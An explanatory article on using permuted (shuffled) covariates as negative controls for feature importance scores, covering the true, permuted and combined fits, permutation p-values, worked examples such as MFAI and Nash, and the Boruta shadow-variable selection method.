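# Permuted-covariate negative controls for feature importance

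## Importance scores and the different ways of shuffling data

A permuted-covariate negative control checks feature importance methods, which score how much a predictive model relies on each input. The analyst shuffles the values within every input column to break the relationship between the inputs and the outcome, then retrains the model on either the shuffled columns alone (a permuted fit) or the shuffled and real columns together (a combined fit). The shuffled columns' scores show how much importance the method gives to noise.

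People often use importance scores to decide what to investigate in the world, not only to describe a model. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts a disease from a set of genes, where specialists would study the important genes further. A high score for an uninformative gene could therefore lead to expensive, wasted research. It is easy to mistake an uninformative gene for an important one because the scores have no natural zero for comparison, and a flexible model will fit some of the noise in any finite sample.

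scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)*, a worked example from a widely used Python library, has a nice case of this. The developers took passenger records from the Titanic and added two columns of random numbers, one with a different value for every passenger and one with only three possible values. They then trained a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) to predict who survived. The forest was right about 100% of the passengers it had trained on and 81.4% of new ones, so it was a decent model that had also memorised its training data. Its built-in importance scores put the many-valued random column among the most important inputs.

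This happens by chance. If a column has nothing to do with the outcome, its correlation with the outcome averages zero over many tables of n rows. In any one table, though, the correlation typically differs from zero by about 1/√(n−1), which is 0.1 for 101 rows and 0.03 for 1,000. With 100 such columns and 101 rows, at least one column will almost certainly have a correlation above 0.2 or below −0.2, and a model that searches through enough patterns will pick it up.

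### The table and the scores

Each of the n rows of the data table is one case (a patient, a passenger). Each of the p columns $X_1, \dots, X_p$ is a covariate, meaning an input variable of the model, and one further column holds the outcome $Y$. The symbol $X_{-j}$ stands for all the covariates except $X_j$. Training produces a function $\hat f$ that predicts $Y$ from the covariates, and a loss $L(Y, \hat f(X))$ measures how wrong the prediction is. An importance score is a number, one per covariate, for how much the fitted model relies on that covariate by some stated measure. The common measures are these:

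- Gain from tree splits. A decision tree divides the rows again and again according to the value of some covariate, and each split reduces the disorder of the outcome within the resulting groups. A covariate's score adds up the reductions from all the splits that use it, averaged over the trees. This is the built-in score from the Titanic example.
- Permutation importance. The analyst shuffles one column in the data given to a model already trained, and records how much the loss rises: $\mathbb{E}[L(Y, \hat f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))] - \mathbb{E}[L(Y, \hat f(X))]$, where $\tilde X_j$ is the shuffled column.
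- Leaving a covariate out, or LOCO (leave-one-covariate-out). The analyst trains a second model $\hat f_{-j}$ without the covariate and records how much worse it does: $\mathbb{E}[L(Y, \hat f_{-j}(X_{-j}))] - \mathbb{E}[L(Y, \hat f(X))]$.
- Gradient and Shapley attributions. Gradient methods measure how fast the prediction changes as one covariate changes. Shapley methods add covariates to the model's available information in every possible combination, and average what each one contributes when it joins.

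The units of these scores are mostly a matter of convention. NeuroData's *Oblique Random Forests* notes that tree-split scores are positive and sum to 1 in the usual software. A forest trained only on noise would therefore still divide a total of 1 among its columns and rank one of them first. Permutation importance has the units of whatever performance measure the analyst picks. In scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, the same model of diabetes progression gives the covariate s5 a score of 0.204 when the measure is R² (the share of variance explained), 0.081 when it is mean absolute percentage error, and 1,013.9 when it is mean squared error. The ranking of the covariates hardly changed between the three measures, although scikit-learn's developers warn that it can.

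Permutation importance and LOCO do have a zero, since a model that ignores a column predicts just as well when that column is scrambled, but trained models seldom ignore a noise column completely. The two random Titanic columns scored close to zero on held-out passengers and noticeably higher on the training passengers. Deciding whether a score is close to zero also requires a scale. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, simulated data with informative covariates in near-duplicate pairs and twelve columns of pure noise. LOCO gave the informative covariates small scores, because the model could lose one member of a pair without much damage. Estimation error gave the noise columns scores of comparable size, so looking for zeros could not separate the two groups.

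Gradient attributions have a different weakness. Their calculation uses the fitted function and the inputs but not the outcome. If the model has fitted noise, a nonzero attribution to the noise column correctly describes the model.

### Negative controls

Laboratory scientists' standard way of handling this sort of problem is to run the experiment without the active ingredient. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) describes a screen for compounds that stop bacteria from growing biofilm, the protective structure around a bacterial community. Some samples get a candidate compound, some get an antibiotic that reliably blocks all biofilm, and some get no compound. The untreated samples should show 0% inhibition. If they show more, something other than the compounds is inhibiting the biofilm, and the readings for the candidates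 are suspect too.

The untreated samples are a negative control: a run or variable without any real signal, there to show what the method reports when there is nothing to find. These controls do sometimes fail. In a brain-stimulation study that Hunter and colleagues discuss, the researchers expected no change among participants who received no intervention, and some of those participants showed a significant change in response accuracy anyway. That made any apparent effect of the stimulation on accuracy much harder to interpret. (The term itself is loose. Hunter and colleagues point out that some researchers also apply it to a group on the current standard treatment, which is a different thing.)

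Epidemiologists adapted the idea from the laboratory to data analysis, where the analyst often cannot withhold the active ingredient and has to find a suitable variable instead. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) describes two frameworks. In one, a control variable must have no causal connection to the exposure or outcome under study and must be open to the same biases as the variable it stands in for. The other relaxes the shared-bias requirement and uses many controls together. Their estimates form an empirical null distribution, which may well not be centred on zero, and the researcher compares the estimate of interest with it. The paper that introduced this approach used 37 negative controls in one application and 67 in another.

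Permuted covariates combine elements of both frameworks. Each real covariate has a permuted copy, so together the copies provide a null baseline, the range of importance scores that covariates without signal receive. The copies have no real connection to the outcome because the analyst picked the new order at random.

In the Titanic example, the random column with many distinct values scored far higher on tree-split gain than the random column with three values, because many distinct values give a tree many places to split. A column of random numbers would therefore be a poor baseline for a covariate like the passenger's sex. A shuffled copy of the sex column has the same two values in the same proportions, so this bias affects the copy as it affects the original. However, the copy lacks the original's correlations with the other covariates.

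### Two meanings of "irrelevant"

A covariate is marginally irrelevant if it is statistically independent of the outcome when looked at alone, $X_j \perp Y$. It is conditionally irrelevant if it adds no information about the outcome once all the other covariates are known, $X_j \perp Y \mid X_{-j}$. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a doctor and a set of biomarkers. The doctor may want to know which biomarkers have any association with the disease, or which are worth measuring given that the others are already on file.

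A covariate can be marginally irrelevant but highly relevant conditionally. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the results of two fair coin tosses, and $Y$ is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Knowing only $X_1$ leaves the odds on $Y$ even, so $X_1$ is marginally irrelevant. But once $X_2$ is known, $X_1$ determines $Y$ exactly, which makes it about as conditionally relevant as a covariate can be.

The reverse is probably more common in real data. Suppose $Y$ equals $X_1$, and $X_2$ is $X_1$ with a little measurement error. Then $X_2$ predicts $Y$ very well on its own but adds nothing once $X_1$ is included.

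Ewald and colleagues argue that no single importance score can give insight into both marginal and conditional association, so it helps to know which kind a score measures. LOCO measures conditional association, so the noisy copy scores zero if the model is good enough. Permutation importance is harder to classify. A perfect model of the two coins has 100% accuracy, and shuffling either coin reduces it to 50%, so a marginally irrelevant covariate gets a large score. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) includes this mismatch and its reverse, in which a covariate depends on the outcome but has a permutation importance of zero. According to Raskutti and colleagues, tree-split gain doesn't cleanly target either kind of association. If two columns are identical, the trees sometimes split on one and sometimes on the other, so both get positive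 scores.

A permuted covariate is an extreme case, irrelevant in both senses, because its order is independent of the outcome and of every real column. The noisy copy $X_2$ could score far above every permuted covariate even though it adds no information about the outcome beyond $X_1$.

### Three shuffles of one small table

So far "shuffling" has meant scrambling the covariates, but there are three ways to break the link between covariates and outcome. The table below shows each one on made-up data for four people, with height in centimetres and weight in kilograms as covariates and lung capacity in litres as the outcome. Each cell gives height, weight and lung capacity, in that order.

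| | Original | Column-wise shuffle | Whole-row shuffle | Outcome shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 150, 50 → 3 | 180, 60 → 3 | 180, 70 → 3 | 150, 50 → 5 |
| Row 2 | 160, 60 → 5 | 150, 80 → 5 | 150, 50 → 5 | 160, 60 → 4 |
| Row 3 | 170, 80 → 4 | 160, 50 → 4 | 160, 60 → 4 | 170, 80 → 6 |
| Row 4 | 180, 70 → 6 | 170, 70 → 6 | 170, 80 → 6 | 180, 70 → 3 |
| Correlation of height and weight | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
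| Correlation of height and lung capacity | 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Correlation of weight and lung capacity | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

All three shuffles keep the same four heights, four weights and four lung capacities, so each column's distribution is unchanged. They differ in which links between columns they break.

The column-wise shuffle gives each covariate its own random order. This breaks both the link between the covariates and the outcome and the link between height and weight, which is why a person of 150 cm can end up with a weight of 80 kg. The whole-row shuffle applies the same random order to all the covariates (here, everyone's measurements move down one row and the last person's go to the top). Each height stays with its own weight, so the correlation remains 0.8 and only the link to lung capacity is broken. The outcome shuffle leaves the covariates in place and shuffles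 the lung capacities, which also preserves the link between height and weight.

The last two columns of the table contain the same four people with the same four lung capacities, listed in a different order. In general, for any whole-row shuffle there is an outcome shuffle that gives the same data apart from row order. If the training procedure does not depend on row order, the two shuffles are therefore interchangeable in a permuted fit. They are not interchangeable in a combined fit, because whole-row shuffling produces permuted covariates that can be included alongside the real ones while the real ones keep their signal, whereas an outcome shuffle removes the signal from every covariate.

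Under the column-wise shuffle, weight correlates with lung capacity at 0.6, which is stronger than the correlation for the real weights. This is unremarkable, because a typical chance correlation with four rows is 0.58. Shuffling removes a link on average over all possible orders, but any single order can leave a sizeable correlation by chance. These chance correlations tend to be smaller in a bigger table, and repeating the shuffle shows their typical size.

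### Shuffling after training and shuffling before it

Permutation importance and the permuted-covariate control have similar names and both scramble columns, and people confuse them. An older scikit-learn example, which survives in Debian's source archive, describes permutation importance as shuffling the covariates and refitting the model, but the method involves no refitting. A contributor corrected the error in June 2025, according to the revision history of scikit-learn's *Feature importances with a forest of trees*.

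To compute permutation importance, the analyst trains the model on the real data (the true fit) and measures its performance $s$ on some evaluation data. The analyst then shuffles column $j$ of the evaluation data, measures the same model's new performance $s_{k,j}$, and repeats this $K$ times. The score is the average drop, $s - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k s_{k,j}$. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, stress that the model stays fixed throughout. The score therefore measures how much worse this particular model performs without the information in a real column that it learned to use.

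For the negative control, the analyst shuffles the columns before training the model, then computes their importance scores. Any use the model makes of these columns is therefore learned from noise. The score estimates how much importance this training procedure, with this number of rows and this importance measure, gives to columns with no information about the outcome, not the importance of a real covariate.

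In Burk and colleagues' terms, permutation importance on a single fitted model concerns the *model*, while any method that involves refitting concerns the *learner*, the algorithm that produces models from data. The permuted-covariate control involves refitting, so it concerns the learner. It also takes more computation than permutation importance, because it needs at least one extra round of training rather than only extra predictions.

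The order of operations matters for what can go wrong, too. Ewald and colleagues construct a case with two identical covariates, $X_1 = X_2$, both independent of the outcome, and a model that predicts $x_1 - x_2$. On real data that difference is always zero, so the model in effect ignores its inputs, and its expected squared error is 1. Shuffle $X_1$ after training and the two columns no longer cancel. The expected error goes up to 3, for a permutation importance of 2, and yet neither covariate carries any information about the outcome. The shuffle has produced pairs of values that never occur together in the data, and the score reflects what the model does with them. (Correlated covariates cause trouble for the control as well, by a different route.)

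The two procedures can also be combined, which probably adds to the confusion. The control works with any importance score, including permutation importance. In that case, the analyst shuffles the columns, trains the model on them, then shuffles each column again in the evaluation data and measures how much worse the model performs. On held-out data these scores should scatter around zero, and the analyst needs to know how wide the scatter is.

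## The case for permuted covariates: comparing true, permuted and combined fits

The main argument for permuted covariates is that they let the analyst directly measure the null baseline, which is the score that a column of noise would get. No simple formula gives this score for a boosted-tree model, which adds small trees that each correct the errors of the trees before them. The analyst can find it by running the whole procedure on shuffled columns.

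The method works with any model that is practical to retrain. It requires no assumption about the shape of the relationship between covariates and outcome and, unlike knockoffs, no model of how the covariates are distributed.

A permuted fit can also catch mistakes in the code. Suppose a preparation step replaces each postcode with the average outcome of the rows that share it, and most postcodes have only one or two rows. The new column then largely repeats each row's own outcome and gets a huge importance score. If the analyst shuffles the postcodes before that step, they still get a huge score, which makes the mistake obvious.

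### The three fits

With p covariates, B shuffles and R training seeds (a seed fixes the random choices that a training run makes), the procedure goes like this:

1. Fix the importance score and the training procedure, including the way it chooses settings such as tree depth. Neither may change from here on.
2. Run the true fit. Train on the p real covariates with each of the R seeds, and record each covariate's average score, $S_j$.
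3. Shuffle each raw column with its own random order, leave the outcome in place, and put the shuffled columns through the same preparation steps as the real ones.
4. Run the permuted fit. Train on the p shuffled columns alone, again with R seeds, and record their average scores, $S^*_j$.
5. Run the combined fit. Train on the real and shuffled columns side by side, and record the average scores of all 2p columns.
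6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until there are B shuffles in all.

With R seeds and B shuffles, the comparison takes R(1 + 2B) training runs. Five seeds and 99 shuffles require 995 runs, which is feasible for a small forest but not for a large neural network.

Adding seeds does not replace adding shuffles, because twenty models trained on the same shuffle with different seeds are all fitted to data with the same chance correlations. Each type of fit should also use the same number of seeds. If the analyst averages the true scores over ten seeds and the shuffled scores over one, the shuffled scores will vary more for that reason alone, and the null baseline will look wider than it is.

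The true fit gives the importance scores to be judged. The permuted fit shows how much importance the procedure assigns to covariates that have no real association with the outcome. In the combined fit, the real and permuted columns compete within one model, under the same settings and with the same number of trees, so the analyst can see whether the real columns score higher.

Users of the control hope that every covariate scores low in the permuted fit. In the combined fit, they hope that the real covariates keep roughly their scores from the true fit and that the permuted ones score near zero. Some real covariates may score no better than noise, which is fine because they may be irrelevant.

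### When the pattern is different

High scores in the permuted fit, comparable with those in the true fit, usually mean that the model has memorised its training rows. Computing the scores on held-out rows should lower them. If the permuted fit also predicts held-out outcomes clearly better than chance, something is wrong with the experiment, because properly shuffled columns can't do that. Perhaps a row identifier is still in the table, or the shuffle came after a step that had already leaked the outcome.

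When real and permuted columns get about the same scores in the combined fit, the procedure has failed to distinguish the data from noise, but the covariates may still matter. With 400 rows, chance correlations are typically about 0.05, so a real correlation of that size would be easy to miss. If the model predicts held-out outcomes no better than their average does, it has probably not picked up any signal. If it predicts them well and the real and permuted columns still score alike, I would suspect the importance measure.

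When just one real covariate scores like its permuted copy, this shows only that the procedure cannot detect anything that covariate adds to the others. The procedure may be assigning its importance to a near-duplicate column.

The real covariates' scores may also drop sharply in the combined fit, most likely because the added noise columns have changed the model. For example, a random forest that samples a few columns at each split will now sample the informative ones less often. The scores in the true fit could still be sound.

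A more confusing result is that permuted columns score close to zero on their own but get sizeable scores in the combined fit. This can happen with boosted trees. Analysts often stop training once held-out error stops improving, which happens almost at once when every column is permuted. The model then has only a few trees, so no column accumulates much of a score. When informative columns are present, training may go on for hundreds of trees, and the noise columns pick up some splits. The permuted fit's baseline is then too low, and an analyst who skipped the combined fit could easily conclude that irrelevant real covariates matter.

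### A calculation with three covariates

The numbers in this example come from a calculation, not an experiment. The data have 400 rows and three independent covariates, each with variance 1. The outcome is $Y = 0.5X_1 + \varepsilon$, so $X_2$ and $X_3$ are irrelevant. The noise $\varepsilon$ also has variance 1. The model is a linear regression. A column's score is the sum of squares it explains, which is how much the total squared error on the 400 rows would rise if the analyst removed that column.

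The expected score of column j is approximately

$$400\,\beta_j^2 + \sigma^2,$$

where $\beta_j$ is the column's true coefficient and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the part of the outcome that the columns in the model cannot explain. The first term is signal. The second is luck: giving the model one more coefficient always lets it fit the training rows a bit better, and for a noise column the average gain is $\sigma^2$.

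In the true fit $\sigma^2 = 1$, so $X_1$ scores 400 × 0.25 + 1 = 101, and $X_2$ and $X_3$ score 1 each. In the permuted fit no column has any signal. The contribution of $X_1$ to the outcome is still there, but the model no longer has the column that explains it, so that contribution counts as noise and $\sigma^2$ rises to 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. In the combined fit $X_1$ is available again and $\sigma^2$ goes back to 1. (Chance correlations between the columns alter the score of $X_1$ by less than 2%.)

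| Fit | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | Each permuted column | Total | Permuted columns' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 101 | 1 | 1 | – | 103 | – |
| Permuted | – | – | – | 1.25 | 3.75 | 100% (33% each) |
| Combined | 101 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 106 | 3% (0.9% each) |

The raw scores show the pattern users hope for. $X_1$ scores about 80 times the baseline from the permuted fit and keeps its score in the combined fit, while the scores of the noise variables $X_2$ and $X_3$ look like noise.

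The permuted fit's baseline is slightly too high, though, since an irrelevant real covariate scores 1 and a permuted column scores 1.25. In this kind of regression, the ratio is $1/(1-R^2)$, where $R^2$ is the share of the outcome's variance that the real covariates explain. Here $R^2$ is 0.2, so the difference hardly matters. If the real covariates explained 90% of the variance, a permuted column fitted without them would score ten times as much as an irrelevant real covariate, and a weak but genuine effect could fall below the baseline. The combined fit avoids this problem because it includes the real covariates, which account for their share of the variance.

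The last column of the table shows an easy mistake to make with tree-split scores, which usually sum to 1. Three permuted columns that share 100% must average 33% each, however many rows the data has, and 18 would average 5.6%. This average depends only on the number of columns, so it doesn't measure how much the model relied on noise.

An analyst who compares shares across fits would see 33% for each permuted column in the permuted fit and 1% for $X_2$ in the true fit, and could wrongly conclude that noise matters far more than a real covariate. The mistake can also make the method look better than it is. The permuted columns' shares fall from 33% each when fitted alone to about 3% in total in the combined fit, which looks as if adding the real covariates had removed nearly all the importance assigned to noise, but the raw scores only fell from 1.25 to 1.

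So rescaled scores are not comparable across separate fits, but they are comparable within the combined fit, because all six columns share the same total. If the software only reports shares, the analyst can multiply them by the amount the whole model explains. In this example, the outcome's total variation is about 500 (400 rows times a variance of 1.25). The true fit explains 103 of that (21%), and the permuted fit explains 3.75 (0.75%).

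### Turning the comparison into a p-value

The B permuted fits provide B shuffled scores for each column, $S^*_{j,1}, \dots, S^*_{j,B}$. The p-value for column j is one plus the number of shuffled scores at least as large as the true score, divided by one plus the number of shuffles:

$$p_j = \frac{1 + \#\{b : S^*_{j,b} \ge S_j\}}{1 + B}.$$

If no covariate is related to the outcome, the real table is one more random arrangement of the same values. The true score is therefore equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking of true and shuffled scores, and its chance of being in the top k is k/(B + 1). The numerator includes a 1 because the true score itself occupies one of those places.

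People often leave out the two 1s and report the plain fraction of shuffled scores that reach the true score. Phipson and Smyth (2010) showed in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that, with m random shuffles and a significance threshold of α, the chance of a false positive is then $(\lfloor m\alpha \rfloor + 1)/(m + 1)$, where the brackets mean rounding down. For 20 shuffles and a 5% threshold, the chance is 2/21, or 9.5%, nearly double the intended rate.

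The damage is greater when there are many tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each. Even if no gene differs between the groups under study, about 30 genes will beat all 1,000 of their permuted scores and get a p-value of exactly zero. Corrections for multiple testing can't remove them, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. (The version with the 1s errs very slightly on the cautious side when random shuffles can repeat, but this only matters for tables so small that they have few distinct arrangements.)

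Even with the 1s added, the possible p-values lie on a grid that is coarse when there are few shuffles (*permApprox*, 2026). With B shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 19 shuffles can give a p-value no lower than 0.05, and 99 can give one no lower than 0.01.

This takes a lot of computation when there are many covariates. If 20 covariates are all irrelevant and their tests are independent, the chance that at least one gets a p-value of 0.05 or less is as high as 64%. Dividing the threshold by 20 corrects for this, but a p-value of 0.0025 or less requires at least 399 shuffles.

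A cheaper option is to compare every true score with the largest score from each shuffle. With $M_b = \max_k S^*_{k,b}$, the p-value becomes

$$p_j^{\max} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : M_b \ge S_j\}}{1 + B}.$$

Nineteen shuffles are now enough to reach a p-value of 0.05 however many columns there are, because the largest score across columns already accounts for their number. In the three-covariate example, with many shuffles, a single column would need a score of about 4.8 to be significant at the 5% level by the first formula and about 7.1 by the second. $X_1$ has an expected score of 101, well above both thresholds.

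The largest score, which sets the baseline, tends to come from the kind of column the measure is biased towards. Tree-split gain is biased towards columns with many distinct values, like the random column in the Titanic example, so a yes/no covariate has to outscore columns quite unlike it.

A small p-value from either formula is evidence only that some covariate is related to the outcome. The shuffle broke the link between the outcome and every covariate, so the permuted fits show only what scores to expect when no covariate matters. They don't show how an irrelevant $X_2$ scores alongside a relevant $X_1$, so $p_2$ does not test whether $X_2$ matters given $X_1$.

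Sometimes this does no harm. In the three-covariate example, an irrelevant $X_2$ scores 1 against a baseline of 1.25, so the test is a little too strict. With boosted trees that stop early, the test is too lenient. The true fit has hundreds of trees and the permuted fits have a few, so irrelevant covariates can get very small p-values.

Shuffling each column separately also breaks the links between covariates. The real table counts as "one more random arrangement" only if the covariates are independent of each other. If they aren't, a small p-value could partly reflect their correlations. Shuffling whole rows avoids this problem in the permuted fit.

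The combined fit is better for judging individual covariates because it compares them with permuted copies in a model that still contains the real signal. Boruta, a method for selecting covariates, bases its decision rule on that comparison.

### Film genres and film ratings

In *MFAI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran all three fits on MovieLens 100K, a standard set of film ratings. It covers 943 users and 1,682 films, and 94% of the possible ratings are missing. Another 18 yes/no columns record each film's genres.

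MFAI is a form of matrix factorisation, which fills in missing ratings by giving each film a few numbers, called factors, and each user a matching set. The predicted rating is the film's first number times the user's first number, plus the second times the second, and so on. One pair of numbers might turn out to describe how much action the film has and how much the user likes action.

MFAI adds boosted trees that predict each film's factors from its genres. A film's factors stay close to the prediction when it has few ratings but can move away from it when it has many. A genre's importance for a factor is the total gain from splits that use that genre across all the trees, plus partial credit for splits where the genre stands in for a missing value.

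Wang and colleagues shuffled each genre column separately and called the result a negative control. They trained MFAI on the 18 real genres, on the 18 shuffled genres, and on all 36 columns together, using the same initial parameter values each time. Using the same initial values matters more here than in an ordinary regression, because the trees predict factors that MFAI estimates during training. The second factor in one fit could therefore describe something different from the second factor in another.

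In the true fit, Drama scored highest for the first factor, with smaller contributions from Children's, Comedy, Film-Noir, Horror and War. Action and Children's led the second factor, and Musical, Children's and Comedy led the third. The shuffled genres all scored low when fitted without the real ones. In the combined fit, both real and shuffled genres scored very close to what they had in the separate fits, which is the pattern users of the control hope for.

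The split gains were raw sums, so the comparison across fits avoids the rescaling mistake, but the scale of the factors can still affect it. Doubling every film's number for a factor and halving every user's leaves the predicted ratings unchanged but quadruples the split gains, which are sums of squares. MFAI limits such rescaling by assuming in advance that the users' numbers have a variance of 1, so I think the comparison is reasonable, though slightly less clean than with a fixed outcome column.

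MFAI also adds one tree per round until its fit converges, so the shuffled genres could have scored low in the permuted fit because training ended early. The combined fit makes this less of a concern, since the shuffled genres scored low there too. The statistical evidence is weaker, because Wang and colleagues describe only one permuted matrix and compare bar charts by eye. With one shuffle, the p-value for a given genre cannot be lower than 0.5.

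The MFAI paper also reports a simulation in which the informative columns were known. The model used ten covariates for 1,000 rows: three informative ones, three made by permuting the rows of the informative ones, and four columns of random numbers. The seven uninformative columns scored nearly zero, even with 90% of the main matrix missing. The scores were shares that summed to 1, which is harmless here because all ten columns were in the same fit.

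It was an easy test, though, because the informative covariates explained 95% of the variance in the factors, leaving little for the noise columns to fit by chance. Film genres probably explain much less. Wang and colleagues did not run the control on their other real dataset, which combined gene activity in human brain tissue with the brain region and age period of each sample.

### Measuring errors instead of importance

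An analyst can also apply this idea without importance scores, by giving a method useless covariates and checking whether its estimates get worse. Denault, Tayeb and colleagues (2025), in *Covariate-moderated Empirical Bayes Matrix Factorization*, did this for a more general method that includes MFAI as a special case. In 100 simulated datasets whose covariates were pure noise, their method was no less accurate than an otherwise similar method that used no covariates.

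They generated those noise covariates from scratch and did not run a permuted fit or the three-way comparison on any data. For the films, they hid some of the ratings and checked how well each method predicted them. Their method and MFAI, which both used the genres, predicted better than the version without genres. This is useful evidence, independent of any importance score, that the genres carry information.

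In the simulations with noise covariates, MFAI was much less accurate than the method without covariates. Denault and colleagues attributed its poor results to simulated data that did not suit MFAI's assumptions. Comparing importance scores would not have revealed the difference in accuracy, because it compares columns within one model, not one model with another.

Denault (2025) used shuffling in *Nash*. Nash is a linear regression method for data with very many covariates. It uses a neural network to set how strongly each coefficient is pulled towards zero, based on side information about the covariates, such as which group each one belongs to. If most covariates in a group have no effect, Nash can learn to shrink that whole group.

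Denault simulated data with 500 rows and between 100 and 10,000 covariates. In one setting, the covariates fell into five equal groups, ranging from one with no effects to one where every covariate had a strong effect. In the other, each covariate had a position on a line between 0 and 3, and the typical size of its effect varied smoothly with position, except in two stretches where all effects were zero.

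Nash ran with the real side information, with none, and with the side information shuffled across covariates as a negative control. The table gives the root mean squared error (lower is better) with 95% confidence intervals.

| Side information | Number of covariates | Real | None | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 100 | 0.0198 ± 0.0005 | 0.0213 ± 0.0007 | 0.0218 ± 0.0007 |
| Group | 500 | 0.0412 ± 0.008 | 0.129 ± 0.009 | 0.135 ± 0.009 |
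| Group | 1,000 | 0.321 ± 0.005 | 0.459 ± 0.07 | 0.473 ± 0.08 |
| Group | 10,000 | 0.407 ± 0.06 | 0.509 ± 0.03 | 0.519 ± 0.03 |
| Position | 100 | 0.0191 ± 0.0006 | 0.0183 ± 0.0005 | 0.0193 ± 0.0006 |
| Position | 500 | 0.0512 ± 0.008 | 0.129 ± 0.007 | 0.132 ± 0.008 |
| Position | 1,000 | 0.403 ± 0.007 | 0.429 ± 0.008 | 0.483 ± 0.07 |
| Position | 10,000 | 0.482 ± 0.008 | 0.503 ± 0.02 | 0.532 ± 0.05 |

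Comparing the results with real side information to those with none doesn't show whether the information itself helps, because adding it also lets the neural network treat different covariates differently. That flexibility might improve the results even if the side information meant nothing. The shuffled version has the same flexibility but no information. Its errors are close to those of the version with no side information. With 500 covariates, they are around three times as large as with the real side information, so the improvement in that case must come from the information.

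Denault concludes that Nash performs about as well with shuffled side information as with none, but useless side information probably makes it slightly less accurate. Although the confidence intervals overlap in every row, the shuffled version has the larger error in all eight, by between 2% and 13%. If shuffled side information made no difference and the rows were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 256.

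In the row for position with 100 covariates, real side information gave an error of 0.0191, no better than the 0.0183 without any and almost the same as the 0.0193 with shuffled positions. Nash apparently could not learn enough from so few covariates about how effects varied along the line for the positions to help.

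## Shadow variables: turning the comparison into a selection rule

A combined fit gives each covariate an importance score but doesn't determine which covariates to select. Some real covariates score far above the permuted ones, others score about the same, and the analyst has to choose a cutoff between them. Between 2003 and 2010, several groups of researchers developed ways to choose it automatically.

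### From one random probe to a copy of every column

Stoppiglia, Dreyfus and colleagues (2003) did this without trees. They ranked covariates by repeatedly picking the one most correlated with the outcome, then removing what it explained from the outcome and the remaining covariates. They also included a random column, called a probe, in the ranking. If a covariate ranks below a probe, there is no evidence that it is better than noise.

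Tuv, Borisov and colleagues (2009) applied the idea to ensembles of trees in *Feature Selection with Ensembles, Artificial Variables, and Redundancy Elimination*. They used a permuted copy of every covariate, called an artificial contrast, instead of a generic probe. Each contrast is subject to the same tree-split bias as its original, as the shuffled sex column was in the Titanic example.

The ACE algorithm (artificial contrasts with ensembles) runs several rounds. In each round, it makes new permuted copies of the covariates and fits a small forest of 20 to 50 trees to the originals and copies together. The threshold for each round is a high percentile of the copies' importance scores. ACE then uses a paired t-test across the rounds to check whether a covariate consistently scores above the threshold. It discards covariates that a more important one could replace at the trees' splits, subtracts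 the remaining covariates' predictions from the outcome, and searches again for weaker effects. This is meant to produce a compact set of covariates without redundant members.

Boruta uses the same permuted copies but keeps the redundant covariates. In *Feature Selection with the Boruta Package*, Kursa and Rudnicki (2010) call the copies shadows.

### Boruta step by step

1. Copy every covariate and shuffle each copy with its own random order. If there are fewer than five covariates, make five shadows anyway.
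2. Fit a random forest to the real covariates and the shadows together, and compute an importance score for every column.
3. Find the shadow with the highest score. Every real covariate that scores higher gets a hit.
4. Compare the number of hits each undecided covariate has collected so far with the number of heads expected from a fair coin. Confirm the covariate if it has far more hits than that, and reject it if it has far fewer.
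5. Delete the rejected covariates, throw away all the shadows, and go back to step 1. Stop when every covariate has a decision or when the number of rounds reaches a preset limit. Any covariates still undecided are labelled tentative.

Boruta computes permutation importance separately for each tree, then divides the average fall in accuracy by its standard deviation across trees. This ratio is called a Z score, but Kursa and Rudnicki warn that it does not follow the standard normal distribution. The usual cut-offs for Z scores therefore don't apply, so Boruta uses the shadows to set one.

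One round is not enough, because scores vary a lot from forest to forest. In Kursa and Rudnicki's example with ozone measurements, the highest score any shadow got in a single forest was above the lowest scores of five covariates that Boruta later confirmed. Deleting rejected covariates also helps. In another example, the scores of the important covariates rose as Boruta deleted the noise columns, and one important covariate became distinguishable from the noise only after the first deletions.

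The package has changed since 2010. The original version began with three warm-up stages, which compared covariates with the fifth, third and second best shadow and could reject covariates but not confirm them. It also did not correct for the number of covariates. Kursa (2022), in *Boruta for those in a hurry*, reports that later versions dropped the warm-up and added a correction.

The manual for version 10.0.0, *Wrapper Algorithm for All Relevant Feature Selection* (Kursa and Rudnicki, 2026), lists the current defaults: a significance level of 0.01, a Bonferroni correction (which divides the level by the number of covariates), at most 100 rounds, and 500 trees per forest. The score is still the Z score, but the forest software has changed twice, most recently in this version, so an old script may give slightly different results even with the same seed.

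### The coin test

Suppose a covariate has an even chance of beating the best shadow in each round. After N rounds its number of hits follows a binomial distribution with mean N/2 and standard deviation √N/2. (*Development of a diagnostic predictive model for determining child stunting in Malawi*, which used Boruta, puts the standard deviation at 0.25N, but that is the variance.) With p covariates and level α, Boruta confirms a covariate with h hits if

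$$P(\text{Binomial}(N, 0.5) \ge h) < \alpha/p,$$

and rejects it if the probability of h hits or fewer is below the same threshold.

With 50 covariates and a level of 0.01, the threshold is 0.0002. A covariate that wins every round has a tail probability of $2^{-12}$, or 0.00024, after 12 rounds, which is slightly too high. After 13 rounds it is 0.00012, and Boruta confirms the covariate. Boruta likewise rejects a covariate that loses all of the first 13 rounds. A single loss delays confirmation until round 17. If a covariate is still undecided at round 100, Boruta confirms it if it has at least 69 hits and rejects it if it has at most 31.

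The number of covariates has little effect on the number of rounds. With 5,000 covariates, an unbeaten covariate needs 19 rounds instead of 13.

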